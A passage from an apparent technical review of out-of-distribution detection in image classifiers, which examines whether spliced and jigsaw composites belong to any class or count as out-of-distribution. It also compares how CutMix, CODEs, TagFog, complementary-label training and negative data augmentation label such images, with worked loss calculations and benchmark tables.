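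These experiments support the first step of the argument, but only indirectly. A rearranged silhouette contains all the parts of one object, and most people still couldn't name it. A 2 by 2 composite contains only a quarter of each source photograph, which should make each class harder to recognise. But it also has colour and texture, which silhouettes lack, and up to four classes to find. An ear covered in tabby fur may be enough to suggest a cat. Baker and colleagues show a scrambled photograph of a bear with its texture intact, and find it much harder to recognise than a plain silhouette, but they offer it as a demonstration rather than an experiment.

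### Hard cases

The table applies the three criteria based on sources to some awkward composites. "Accepts" means the criterion treats the composite as having no class. The last column is a guess at what a careful viewer would see.

| Composite | Source labels differ | No class above half the area | No object left whole | Does it still show a trained class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small frog inside one patch | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Yes |
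| The top of a 9 on the bottom of a 6 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Yes, an 8 |
| Three corners of cats in their usual places, one of a truck | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Often, probably |
| Background from photographs of four classes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | No, for object classes |
| Squares of four different textures | Accepts | Accepts | Does not apply | Yes, four |
| A complete cat beside a complete truck | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Yes, two |

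The digits are the worst case for criteria based on sources, because halves from two different classes can form a complete member of a third. On a standard calculator display, where the 6 has a top bar and the 9 a bottom bar, there are 90 ways to put the top half of one digit on the bottom half of a different one. Of these, 24 form a proper digit. Sixteen reproduce one of the two sources, as when the top of a 3 and the bottom of a 2 make a 2, and the other eight give a third digit, like the 8 in the table. The problem could also arise for Tang and colleagues, who train on handwritten digits and house numbers, but the share will be different because those digits are less regular and the images are cut into quarters instead of halves.

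Their clothing dataset, Fashion-MNIST, has a similar weakness. It has separate classes for T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts, all photographed from the front in roughly the same position. A composite with one quarter from each still shows an upper-body garment, and a viewer might reasonably call it a shirt.

Whether a composite of three cat corners and one truck corner still shows a cat depends largely on how well the photographs line up. If all three cats face the camera from the same distance, the corners could form most of a face, but they won't if one cat is asleep and another is walking. The restriction on area removes both kinds of composite, which discards few images with ten classes but many with two.

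Background patches seem the easiest way to avoid showing a class when the classes are objects such as "dog" or "lorry", since no object is present. They don't work for scene classes in general, because grass or water may be part of what makes a picture a field or an ocean. Choi and Na point out that clouds and sky occur in pictures of oceans, glaciers and forests, so a patch of sky may not suggest any one of these classes, unlike a patch of waves.

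Even a jigsaw image can still belong to its original class if that class is a texture. A brick wall cut into squares and shuffled is still mostly a picture of bricks, as long as each square holds several of them. When a composite combines four different textures, each patch is a smaller but complete example of its class. Searching for whole objects doesn't help, because a texture has no outline that a cut could interrupt.

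A picture of a complete cat beside a complete truck has two correct labels. If each viewer may give only one, half might write "cat" and half "truck", and the disagreement could look like evidence that the picture shows nothing recognisable. Viewers therefore need to be able to choose more than one class.

### Composites that keep their class

A picture can also combine material from different classes and still clearly belong to one of them. In another experiment, Baker and colleagues filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with surfaces from other objects, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with the stripes of a zebra. In pilot studies, people readily named all 40 by their shape. Everything inside the camel's outline came from the zebra, so classifying the object by the source of most of its pixels would have wrongly made it a zebra.

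Pasting a cut-out dog onto a photograph of a beach produces a picture of a dog on a beach, even if the source photographs have different labels and the beach fills most of the image. Copy-paste augmentation relies on this when it adds cut-out objects to new scenes and keeps their labels. Wang and colleagues mention a similar precaution in ordinary augmentation, where the method preserves what the image shows by pasting patches of the original back into the altered copy or by not cutting important areas.

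These pictures and the composites of Tang and colleagues both come from cutting and pasting, but the cuts are in different places. An object cut out along its outline keeps its class in almost any surroundings. The lines of a fixed grid usually cut through the object, though the formula doesn't guarantee this.

Arrangement alone can also change the class. *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* uses "visual anagrams", single images that look like one thing upright and another when turned by 90 degrees. One shows a dog in one orientation and a boot in the other. The two views have the same pixels, so knowing where the pixels came from isn't enough to determine the class.

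### A workable criterion

The best available test is to show several people a random sample of composites and ask them to mark, from the full list of trained classes, every class they see, or "none". This would identify composites that still show a trained class, such as the frog, the accidental 8 and the cat beside the truck. It also avoids the circularity of using a classifier to decide. The sample should include intact photographs of the same size, to check that people can recognise the classes at that resolution and don't answer "none" every time.

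It makes sense to apply the cheap filters beforehand, such as requiring four different source classes for CIFAR-10.

Checking a method in this way takes little time. If a random sample of 299 composites includes none in which most viewers see a class, then with 95% confidence most viewers would see one in fewer than about 1% of all composites made the same way. With five viewers per picture and five seconds per answer, this takes about two hours of viewing. Tang and colleagues make half of their training images from composites. For CIFAR-10, that would mean 25,000 pictures, and checking them all would take about 174 hours. New composites in each round of training would need new checks.

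The result would apply only to one class list, image size and grid. It would also depend on how long people may look and on the instructions, since the students who wrote "violin" for a rearranged violin did not think it was a real one. A composite in which nobody sees a cat would count as classless, even if a network could recognise one from the fur.

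## Does belonging to no class make an image out-of-distribution?

If nobody can see any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a 2 by 2 splice of a dog, a ship, a frog and a truck, then by the second step of the argument the splice is OOD. Researchers define OOD in several ways, and this conclusion holds under some of those definitions, but for different reasons.

If OOD means "from a different source", belonging to no class doesn't always make an image OOD. A CIFAR-10 photograph may be too blurred for a viewer to identify its class, but it comes from the same source as the rest of the dataset. A cartoon of a dog has a class but comes from a different source. A spliced image may still be OOD, but for a reason other than its lack of a class.

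### Images without a label

Tang and colleagues define in-distribution images as the set $\mathcal{I}$ of all images that could carry a label used in training. No such label fits a spliced image, so it is out-of-distribution by this definition.

This definition doesn't mention a distribution at all, which becomes awkward when Tang and colleagues specify which OOD images are useful for training. They want a set of OOD images whose distribution $P_{eo}$ is close to that of the ID images:

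$$D(P_{\mathcal{I}}, P_{eo}) \leq \delta$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and $\delta$ is a small constant. The set $\mathcal{I}$ contains photographs, drawings and toy models of dogs, but the definition doesn't specify how common each of them is. In the experiments, these frequencies come from the training set. A cartoon dog is then ID by the label rule, even though the distribution used for $P_{\mathcal{I}}$ gives it almost no probability.

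### Images the source doesn't produce

One can instead call an image OOD if the data source never produces it (so it lies outside the support) or almost never does.

Each quarter of the splice is ordinary, and only the combination is strange. Ignoring the one composite in a thousand that the class rule removes, random splicing draws the four quarters independently. The probability of making a composite $x$ with quarters $x_0$ to $x_3$ is then

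$$q(x) = p_0(x_0)\,p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)\,p_3(x_3)$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of quarter $t$ among real images. A real photograph has a probability $p(x)$ that also depends on how well the quarters continue one another. For an ordinary picture of a dog, $p(x)$ is far larger than $q(x)$. For the splice it is far smaller. So the patches can all be in-distribution while the whole image is not.

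Under this definition, the argument doesn't need its first step, that a composite belongs to no class. A composite with three corners from cat images and one from a truck image may still look like a cat, but a camera is about as unlikely to produce it as a composite that shows nothing nameable.

Showing that the source *never* produces such images is harder. Sinha and colleagues assume that their altered images and real images have disjoint supports, and their theorem about image generation depends on this assumption. Their image-generation experiments offer some indirect evidence, because they also tried adding each kind of altered image to the real images instead of the fakes. On CIFAR-10, this raised the Fréchet Inception Distance from 18.64 to 98.09 for jigsaw images and to 90.81 for CutMix images, so both clearly differ from real photographs as a group. Mirror images lowered the distance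 to 16.65 when added as real images and raised it to 124.32 when added as fakes, which makes sense because a mirrored photograph is about as likely as the original.

Random crops don't fit this pattern. Using them as fakes lowered the distance to 15.05, even though a crop of a photograph usually still looks like a photograph. An improvement of this kind therefore can't show that two supports are disjoint.

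Theoretical work, including *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020), often assumes that every possible image has some probability, however small. No image is then outside the support, so support alone can't identify out-of-distribution images, and one needs a threshold for how improbable an image must be to count as one.

### Why low density is not the same as OOD

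Rarity alone doesn't determine which points are outliers, because, as Le Lan and Dinh point out, there are infinitely many ways to divide a distribution into a likely region and a rare one. The obvious way is to count images as OOD when their probability density falls below some threshold. Density is roughly the probability of landing near a point, divided by the size of the neighbourhood. For a standard bell curve, such a threshold can accept everything within 1.96 of the centre, which covers 95% of the probability. Accepting everything except a narrow strip within 0.063 of the centre also covers 95%.

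Density also depends on how one writes the data down. If $f$ is an invertible change of representation, the density after the change is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Suppose an image has only one property, its brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, with density $2x$. A bright image at 0.9 has density 1.8 and a dark one at 0.1 has density 0.2, so the dark image looks like the outlier. If we store $x^4$ instead of $x$, no information is lost, but the density becomes $1/(2x^2)$. This is 0.62 for the bright image and 50 for the dark one, so now the bright image looks like the outlier. If we stored $x^2$, both densities would be 1 and neither image would stand out.

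Le Lan and Dinh show that this works in any number of dimensions. Under weak assumptions, one re-encoding can make any distribution uniform, and another can give each point any chosen density. They conclude that using a density threshold, even with a perfect density model, implicitly assumes that a particular representation is the right one. Membership of the support doesn't depend on the representation in this way, because an event with zero probability still has zero probability after any re-encoding.

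Their proof is for continuous data. Digital images are discrete, so each one has an actual probability, which re-encoding doesn't change. But there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the source hardly ever produces almost any particular photograph either. We can call the splice rare and a dog photograph common only after grouping images into kinds.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* illustrates how the grouping matters with a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A model that counts individual breeds scores a dog as about 100 times more OOD-like than a cat, but for someone who wants to detect other animals, only "dog" and "cat" should count. The paper calls the definition of OOD "ultimately user-defined". A spliced image looks normal if the user describes images by their patches, but not if the user describes them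 by their layout.

The same paper gives a simpler reason why low density can mislead. Suppose ID points follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD points follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1 and equally common. The ID density is 0.054 at −2 and 0.242 at 1, so a density threshold would reject −2 first. But the ratio of OOD to ID density is $e^{2x-2}$, which is 0.0025 at −2 and 1 at 1. A point at −2 is therefore almost certainly ID, while a point at 1 is equally likely to be ID or OOD.

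Computing that ratio requires choosing an OOD distribution first. If it is the distribution of random splices, the ratio for a composite is $q(x)/p(x)$, and the splice of dog, ship, frog and truck is almost certainly OOD. A different choice, such as house numbers, would give a different ratio. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no detection method can guarantee better than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. Intuitively, whatever images a detector accepts, some other source could produce mostly images of that kind.

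These two lines of work disagree about why density models fail in practice. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) report in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that a normalizing flow (a network that computes a density for each image) trained on pictures of clothing gives handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to poor density estimates, while Le Lan and Dinh argue that the difficulty would remain even with a perfect model. Both can be right, since bad estimates may explain the known failures and good estimates still wouldn't guarantee that a model detects outliers.

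Kirichenko and colleagues find that normalizing flows learn local correlations between pixels. Splicing leaves these correlations intact except at the seams, so a flow would probably assign a spliced image nearly the same density as a photograph. If so, a density model is unreliable for judging spliced images, even when it works well on other images.

One proposed fix is to use typicality instead of density, because in many dimensions the densest point can be very unusual. For a standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour image, density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) suggest that this mismatch may explain why models can assign higher density to outliers than to in-distribution data. But typicality also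 depends on a choice of what to measure. The central point is extremely atypical in its distance from the centre but typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for most samples.

### Neither a new class nor a new style

Many papers divide distribution shifts into two kinds. A covariate shift changes how images look but not their labels, as when handwritten characters become typed ones or photographs become cartoons. A semantic shift adds classes that were missing from training. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues note that research on new classes goes by several names, including novelty detection and open set recognition, and refer readers to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) for the differences.

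A spliced image has no label to preserve, so it is not a covariate shift. It also doesn't introduce a new class, as a semantic shift would. CIFAR-10 has no giraffe class, but adding one would give a picture of a giraffe its label, while no added object class would supply a label for the splice.

The difficulty arises because two conditions usually occur together: an image belongs to a new class, and no trained label is correct for it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* includes both when it describes semantic shifts as new classes "where the model has no hope of reaching a correct label". A giraffe meets both conditions, but the splice meets only the second. The splice therefore counts as a semantic shift if the term means only that no trained label is correct, which is the same as the label-based definition.

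Chen and colleagues switch between the two meanings. They define OOD data as data from an unseen class, then use jigsaw images as fake OOD data because shuffling distorts what the original image showed. A shuffled image of a dog comes from a known class, so their definition doesn't cover it without a further step. In training, they do give the fakes their own class, an extra output beside the K real ones. But the fakes are grouped together because they were all made by shuffling, and an ordinary photograph from an unseen class, such as giraffes, was not made that way.

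### Images the model gets wrong

A more practical approach is to judge an image by whether the model's answer can be trusted, regardless of where the image came from. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) uses this as a second way of scoring detectors, called error detection. For corrupted photographs, the detector has to separate shifted images that the model misclassifies from ordinary images that it classifies correctly. The paper doesn't propose this as a definition of OOD, but it can serve as one.

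A detector's score can depend heavily on whether it is meant to detect all shifted images or only those the network misclassifies. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 55.64% of ImageNet photographs brightened to the strongest level in the paper's corruption set. Its maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 70.32% for detecting brightened images in general, and 92.76% for detecting the misclassified ones against ordinary images that the network classified correctly. Missing a brightened photograph of a dog is always an error under the first target, but not under the second if the network still classifies it as a dog.

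Any single label for the splice is wrong, so a confident answer should count as untrustworthy. The ordinary ResNet-18 made this mistake when it confidently labeled raw CIFAR-10 composites. If a network instead gives every class a probability of about 10%, its output is acceptable, and under a strictly model-relative definition the splice stops being a problem for that network, even though its pixels haven't changed.

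The definition is also far too broad for anyone interested in distributions. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies about one test image in seventeen, and under this definition those images would be OOD for that classifier, even though they might be ID for another.

### A dog beside a truck

On the splice, the definitions mostly agree. A photograph of a whole dog beside a whole truck separates them better.

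| Definition | The splice | A dog beside a truck | A very bright dog | A giraffe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trained label fits | OOD | ID if either label will do | ID | OOD |
| The source hardly ever produces it | OOD, judged as a whole image | Depends on how people collected the data | Depends on the lighting in the data | OOD for CIFAR-10 |
| New class or new style | Neither | Neither | New style | New class |
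| The model's answer is untrustworthy | Yes, if it is confident | Depends on what the answer is for | Only if misclassified | Yes, if it is confident |

Guille-Escuret and colleagues count a picture of a dog beside a truck as a distribution shift. Their benchmark, BROAD, uses ImageNet as the in-distribution data and covers twelve datasets in five groups: new classes, adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause errors), synthetic images, corruptions, and images containing several of the trained classes. They argue that if a picture shows a dog next to a cat, either label alone would be an error, and that such errors can be dangerous. A system that screens for dangerous objects might label a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat" and let it through.

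To build the multi-class set, they took 17 classes that ImageNet shares with COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several labelled objects. From the images containing at least two of these classes, they chose the 2,000 in which the second-largest class had the largest area. Whether low or high, the AUROC on these images could reflect how easily any COCO image can be distinguished from ImageNet, rather than the effect of containing several classes. So they also built a control set of 2,000 COCO images with only one of the 17 classes, ignoring any people.

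The table gives AUROC in percent for two detectors on two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The detectors are maximum softmax probability and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes and is averaged here over all layers.

| Detector and network | New classes | Corruptions | Several classes | One-class control |
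|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ViT | 90.56 | 78.62 | 71.93 | 53.16 |
| Softmax, ResNet-50 | 67.25 | 86.71 | 67.52 | 53.32 |
| Mahalanobis, ViT | 89.17 | 95.55 | 26.06 | 46.66 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet-50 | 72.66 | 89.42 | 30.01 | 47.06 |

The softmax detector barely responds to the control images but does detect the multi-class ones. Mahalanobis distance, which is excellent on corruptions, falls far below 50% on the multi-class images, so it scores them as more ordinary than ImageNet photographs. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tried to make detection more consistent across kinds of shift with an ensemble that models several detection scores jointly. Its best version reached 74.79% on multi-class images with the ViT, but with the ResNet-50 it stayed below the plain softmax score.

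The control is useful but imperfect because the single object in its images is usually large, while an image with two classes divides its area between two objects. Smaller objects and more clutter could explain some of the drop in confidence.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reaches the opposite conclusion about such pictures. Human annotators have confirmed that many ImageNet photographs contain several of the dataset's classes, and the paper calls these photographs "clearly ID" because they come from the distribution that the network trained on. Guille-Escuret and colleagues attribute the shift in the COCO photographs to the number of classes, and they use a control meant to rule out the source as the explanation. Calling the COCO photographs OOD and the ImageNet ones ID only because they come from different datasets would therefore not fit their account.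 Under the source-based definition, the ImageNet photographs show that containing several classes isn't enough to make an image OOD.

### Label uncertainty and distribution

The 2025 paper uses these photographs in a broader argument against OOD detection with ordinary classifiers. A classifier's confidence shows how clearly one trained label beats the others, not whether the image comes from a different distribution. Confidence can therefore be low on an in-distribution (ID) image or high on an OOD one. Networks were less confident on the multi-label ImageNet photographs than on other ID images. Uncertainty-based detectors reached an AUROC of only about 60% when separating these photographs from images in ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000 classes.

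A small network trained to separate cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. Feature-based detectors had similar trouble. A ResNet-18 trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy on those classes. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and it gave them almost the same features. The Mahalanobis AUROC for detecting dogs was 53.7%.

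The paper also tests the extra "none of these" class with a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines.

No class stands out in a spliced image, so a classifier should have low confidence in any label, whether or not the image counts as out-of-distribution. A network can therefore learn to be unsure about composites by recognising them as one more kind of unclear picture, without learning anything about which distribution images come from.

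One reply to the general critique is that a user who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers may care more about label uncertainty than about distribution. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also found that the ranking of detectors was remarkably similar whether the target was shifted images or errors, for both corruptions and adversarial attacks, so in those cases asking the "wrong" question is still useful. Label uncertainty would not help with the dog that looks like a truck, because the network misclassifies it with high confidence.

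A second reply concerns the claim that some errors are irreducible. The paper estimated these errors by training a linear classifier to separate the features of known ID and OOD images, and treated whatever the classifier couldn't separate as beyond any feature-based method. Even with features from a very large network, more than 5% error remained on one difficult test. But a linear classifier is not the best possible one, and the estimate applies only to fixed features, whereas training with outliers changes them. The 2025 paper reports that outlier exposure improved detection on most of its tests with new classes, though not on handwritten digits.

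### Outside the distribution, or a damaged photograph?

The strongest reason to call a spliced image OOD is its arrangement. Unedited photographs hardly ever consist of four unrelated quarters with straight seams between them, and this is true regardless of the network or how its label list is interpreted. The lack of a correct label is another reason to withhold a confident answer, but it doesn't make the image OOD.

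One argument for calling the splice a damaged ID image is that ordinary corruptions don't change an image's label. With the strongest Gaussian noise in BROAD, the ResNet-50 classifies only 5.68% of photographs correctly. A noisy photograph of a dog is still labelled a dog, because the label comes from the original photograph and not from what anyone can make out. By the same rule, the splice has four labels and is a badly damaged picture of each of its sources. ReSmooth similarly keeps the original label for jigsaw images.

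Calling the image "damaged" works better for a jigsaw image, which has one source, than for a splice, which has four equally good candidates. "Ambiguous" doesn't fit well either, because an ambiguous picture normally fits several labels and this one, by assumption, fits none. That word is more apt if a network does the labelling, since it may detect frog skin in one quarter and a ship's hull in another even when people recognize nothing. On balance, the case for calling the splice OOD is stronger, as long as it rests on the arrangement of the whole image.

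Whether a splice counts as OOD affects what output the network should be trained to give. If it is OOD, each of the ten classes should get 10%. If it is an equal mixture of dog, ship, frog and truck, those four classes should get 25% each and the rest nothing. The ordinary network's average confidence of 72.53% on composites is too high on either view, so both sides can agree that it needs correcting. They would disagree about a real photograph in which a truck hides three quarters of a dog. Someone who regards composites as damaged photographs has reason to worry that training for equal probabilities will also lower the network's confidence on such a photograph, even though the visible quarter of the dog should be enough to identify it.

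Whether composites count as OOD affects how a detector's test results are scored. Suppose a detector accepts 300 of 1,000 photographs of unfamiliar objects and 20 of 1,000 composites. Its FPR95 is 30% on the photographs alone. If the composites count as OOD and go into the same test set, the FPR95 drops to 16%, although the detector is no better at recognising unfamiliar objects. If they count as damaged ID images, the 980 rejected composites are false alarms. Reporting results on composites separately avoids both problems. This is especially important when the network was trained on composites of the same kind, because it may have learned little more than how to detect seams.

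## What the classifier is told about a composite

Suppose the left half of an image comes from a photograph of a dog and the right half from a photograph of a ship. Training a ten-class CIFAR-10 network on this image requires a target, the output that the network should give. Four methods each assign the image a different target.

In CutMix, Yun and colleagues mix the labels in the same proportions as the pixels:

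$$\tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B$$

Here $y_A$ is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the class of the first photograph and a 0 for every other class, and $y_B$ is the corresponding list for the second photograph. The target is therefore 0.5 for dog and 0.5 for ship. Tang and colleagues set the target to 0.1 for every class. In TagFog, Chen and colleagues add an eleventh output for fake outliers and train the network to give it all the probability. Zhao, Cao and Lin, in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, pick one of the source classes at random and train the network not to choose it.

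| Method | Dog | Ship | The other eight classes | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 each | None |
| CODEs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 each | None |
| TagFog | 0 | 0 | 0 each | 1 |
| Cross-class vicinity | 0 | 0 | Any numbers that add up to 1 | None |

Only CODEs could produce exactly this picture, by drawing each photograph twice. CutMix pastes a rectangle, TagFog shuffles a single photograph, and Zhao and colleagues average ten whole photographs. But the four labelling rules don't depend on these details.

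How a composite is labelled affects the classifier's error. Yun and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-100 with CutMix images and changed only the labels. The error was 14.47% when the labels were proportional to area, 15.17% when both classes always got 0.5, and 15.89% when the class with the larger area got the whole label. Without CutMix, it was 16.45%.

### The suppression loss

The usual loss for a target $y$ and a prediction $p$ is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_k y_k \log p_k$. With a target of $1/K$ for each of $K$ classes, it becomes the suppression loss:

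$$L_{sup} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log p_i$$

Suppose the network gives the dog-ship picture a probability of 0.91 for dog and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. The loss is

$$-0.1 \ln 0.91 - 0.9 \ln 0.01 = 0.01 + 4.14 = 4.15$$

If all ten probabilities are 0.1, the loss is $\ln 10 = 2.30$, which is the minimum.

The formula printed in *CODEs* lacks the minus sign. Without it, the formula gives −4.15 for the confident prediction and −2.30 for the equal one, so minimising it would make the network more confident on composites. This must be a misprint, because the stated goal is equal confidences and the trained networks became less confident on most OOD sets.

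Almost all of the 4.15 comes from the nine small probabilities. As a result, the loss stays high if the network merely divides its confidence between the two correct halves:

| Prediction for the dog-ship picture | Suppression loss | CutMix loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 dog, 0.01 for each other class | 4.15 | 2.35 |
| 0.46 dog, 0.46 ship, 0.01 for each other class | 3.84 | 0.78 |
| 0.30 dog, 0.30 ship, 0.05 for each other class | 2.64 | 1.20 |
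| 0.10 for every class | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Equal probabilities are the best answer in CODEs, but their CutMix loss is nearly as high as that of an answer that gives 91% to dog and little to ship.

To get a low CutMix loss, the network has to recognise both the dog and the ship and estimate how much of the picture each one fills. It can get a low suppression loss just by detecting that the picture is a composite, and a straight seam down the middle may be enough for that.

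### Ruling out the source classes

If $c$ is the class that the network should avoid, Zhao and colleagues use the loss

$$-\log(1 - p_c)$$

They call $c$ a complementary label. For the dog-ship picture, the label is "not dog" half of the time and "not ship" the other half. A network that assigns dog a probability of 0.91 has a loss of 2.41 when the label is "not dog" and 0.01 when it is "not ship".

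A network that assigns 100% probability to "frog" has zero loss in either case. The target penalizes confident predictions for two classes but allows them for the other eight, so it doesn't directly train the network to make less confident predictions.

Forbidding one class can indirectly push the network toward equal probabilities if it can't tell which photographs went into the picture, and this is often hard to tell from an average of ten photographs. If each of the ten classes is equally likely to be the forbidden one, the expected loss is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. That loss is 0.105, compared with 0.250 for a prediction of 0.91 dog. The suppression loss has the same best answer but penalizes overconfidence much more heavily.

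The method also needs at least one class to be missing from the mixture, since otherwise every answer is forbidden. Zhao and colleagues argue that a mixture would almost never contain all ten classes unless it had more than 1,000 photographs. Their proof treats every way of dividing the photographs among the classes as equally likely, so ten photographs of one class are as likely as one of each class, which isn't true of random draws. If the ten classes are equally common, the chance that a mixture includes all of them is only 0.04% with 10 random photographs, but 21% with 20 and 91% with 44. The general claim is wrong, although their usual choice of ten photographs is safe.

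Using too few photographs causes a different problem. With only one, the method trains the network to reject the label "dog" for an ordinary photograph of a dog. Mixtures of five still resembled training images, and Zhao and colleagues explain that rejecting such images lowers the network's confidence on real ones. Detection improved as the number of photographs rose, but improved little more near 20. This target poorly suits a picture that is half dog and half ship, because it has only two sources and both are easy to see.

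Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 in this way and used its confidence to detect OOD images. The average AUROC over eight OOD sets rose from 78.7% to 82.4% for CIFAR-10, from 92.7% to 95.8% for house numbers, and from 75.1% to 78.6% for ten classes of Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet.

The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to interpret because three of the eight OOD sets consist of animals that are also CIFAR-10 classes. One set is birds, one is dogs, and one is cats and dogs. A network that correctly and confidently labels a spaniel as a dog loses points on this test. The house-number classifier doesn't have this problem, because none of its classes is an animal.

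Zhao and colleagues also report better results than Outlier Exposure, with an AUROC of 89.8% against 88.7% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100. But their version of Outlier Exposure used training images distorted with noise as the outliers, an approach Hendrycks and colleagues had already found to work badly. The result therefore gives little evidence about how their method compares with Outlier Exposure trained on real outliers.

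A more useful experiment kept the averaged images and changed their labels. Complementary labels did about 1% better than the alternatives, which included the original label, softened versions of it, and random lists of probabilities. None of the alternatives used equal probabilities, but the random lists come close. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so if each image gets a new random list each time it is used, and the lists favour no class on average, the average loss equals the suppression loss. The result is weak evidence that ruling out classes works slightly better than training towards equal probabilities, since it comes from one dataset and from averaged images instead of splices.

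### An eleventh class

For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues make two jigsaw images from each training photograph, label them all as the eleventh class, and train on them together with the photographs. The full design adds up three losses with equal weights:

1. The ordinary cross-entropy covers all eleven classes.
2. A second loss draws each photograph towards a written description of its class.
3. A third loss draws images with the same label together and pushes images with different labels apart.

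For the second loss, Chen and colleagues ask ChatGPT to describe each class and convert the description to a vector with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. A small extra network, which they train with the classifier, converts the classifier's features for an image to a vector $z$ of the same length. With $\mu_k$ for the description of the correct class and $s$ for the cosine similarity of two vectors, the loss is

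$$-\log \frac{\exp(s(z, \mu_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s(z, \mu_j)/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.1, which magnifies small differences in similarity. If a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.5 to the dog description and 0.3 to each of the other nine, the dog's term is $e^2 = 7.4$ times as large as any other. The fraction is then 0.45 and the loss 0.80. Jigsaw images have no description, so this loss leaves them out.

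The third loss does include the jigsaw images, which all share one label. As a result, the loss pulls a shuffled dog towards a shuffled ship and away from the intact dog it came from.

The label rule in CODEs would exclude all of these jigsaw images, because the patches in each one come from a single photograph and so have the same class. The two methods therefore differ in which images can serve as outliers, as well as in how they use them.

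At test time, Chen and colleagues ignore the eleventh output and compute a detection score from the ten real classes using ReAct, which first limits unusually large values inside the network. Training the eleventh output doesn't guarantee low scores for the other ten. If the dog-ship picture scores 10 for the eleventh class, 6 for dog and 0 for the other nine classes, softmax over all eleven gives the eleventh class 98.2%, so the training loss is only 0.02. Without the eleventh class, softmax gives dog 97.8%.

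Any benefit must therefore come from the features the network learns to recognise jigsaw images. Chen and colleagues found a benefit on CIFAR-100, where adding the fakes without the other two losses lowered the average FPR95. The suppression loss works more directly, because it acts on the ten probabilities that determine the confidence.

### Composites as fake photographs

Sinha and colleagues use composites without any reference to classes. They call the approach negative data augmentation, because the altered images show a network what real data does not look like. Its main use is in a generative adversarial network, where the discriminator's fakes normally all come from the generator, the network that produces images. Sinha and colleagues replace some of them with composites, so the fakes come from the mixture

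$$m = \lambda G + (1-\lambda)\overline{P}$$

where $G$ is the distribution of generated images and $\overline{P}$ that of composites. The $\lambda$ here is the share of generated images among the fakes and has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ in CutMix. Training then solves

$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim m}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

with $p$ for the distribution of real images. For a given generator, the best discriminator outputs $p(x)/(p(x)+m(x))$. If real photographs are never half dog and half ship, then $p(x) = 0$ for our picture and the output should be 0, meaning "certainly fake".

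To compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of the results, one passes generated and real images through a standard image network called Inception, fits a multidimensional bell curve to the features of each set, and measures how far apart the two curves are. With a single feature it would be

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

Means of 0 and 3 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 would give $9 + 1 = 10$. FID compares whole sets of images, so it can't show whether any single image is realistic.

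For CIFAR-10, Sinha and colleagues compared 10,000 generated images with the 10,000 test images. Without any alteration, the FID was 18.64.

| Alteration | Added to the real images | Used as fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 98.09 | 12.61 |
| Stitching | 108.69 | 13.97 |
| CutMix | 90.81 | 15.01 |
| Cutout (a rectangle filled with its average colour) | 79.72 | 14.69 |
| Mixup | 70.64 | 17.29 |
| Random crop | 20.02 | 15.05 |
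| Horizontal flip | 16.65 | 124.32 |

The generator learns to produce composites when they count as real and to avoid them when they count as fakes. Flipping is the only transformation that works better as real data than as fakes. Sinha and colleagues picked the best version of each model by its FID on the same test images. This probably makes all the scores slightly too good, but the differences in the first column are far too large for this to matter.

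Stitching is the closest match to our dog-ship picture, and it did the most damage when used as real data. This supports the previous section's argument from arrangement. It isn't evidence that such pictures belong to no class, because the discriminator had no class labels and would have to reject the left half of one dog joined to the right half of another just as strongly. The experiment therefore can't show whether a classifier's target should be 0.1 for every class or 0.5 for two of them.

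The best results came from using many composites. With jigsaw images, the FID fell steadily as their share of the fakes rose from nothing to three quarters, and was slightly worse at 85%:

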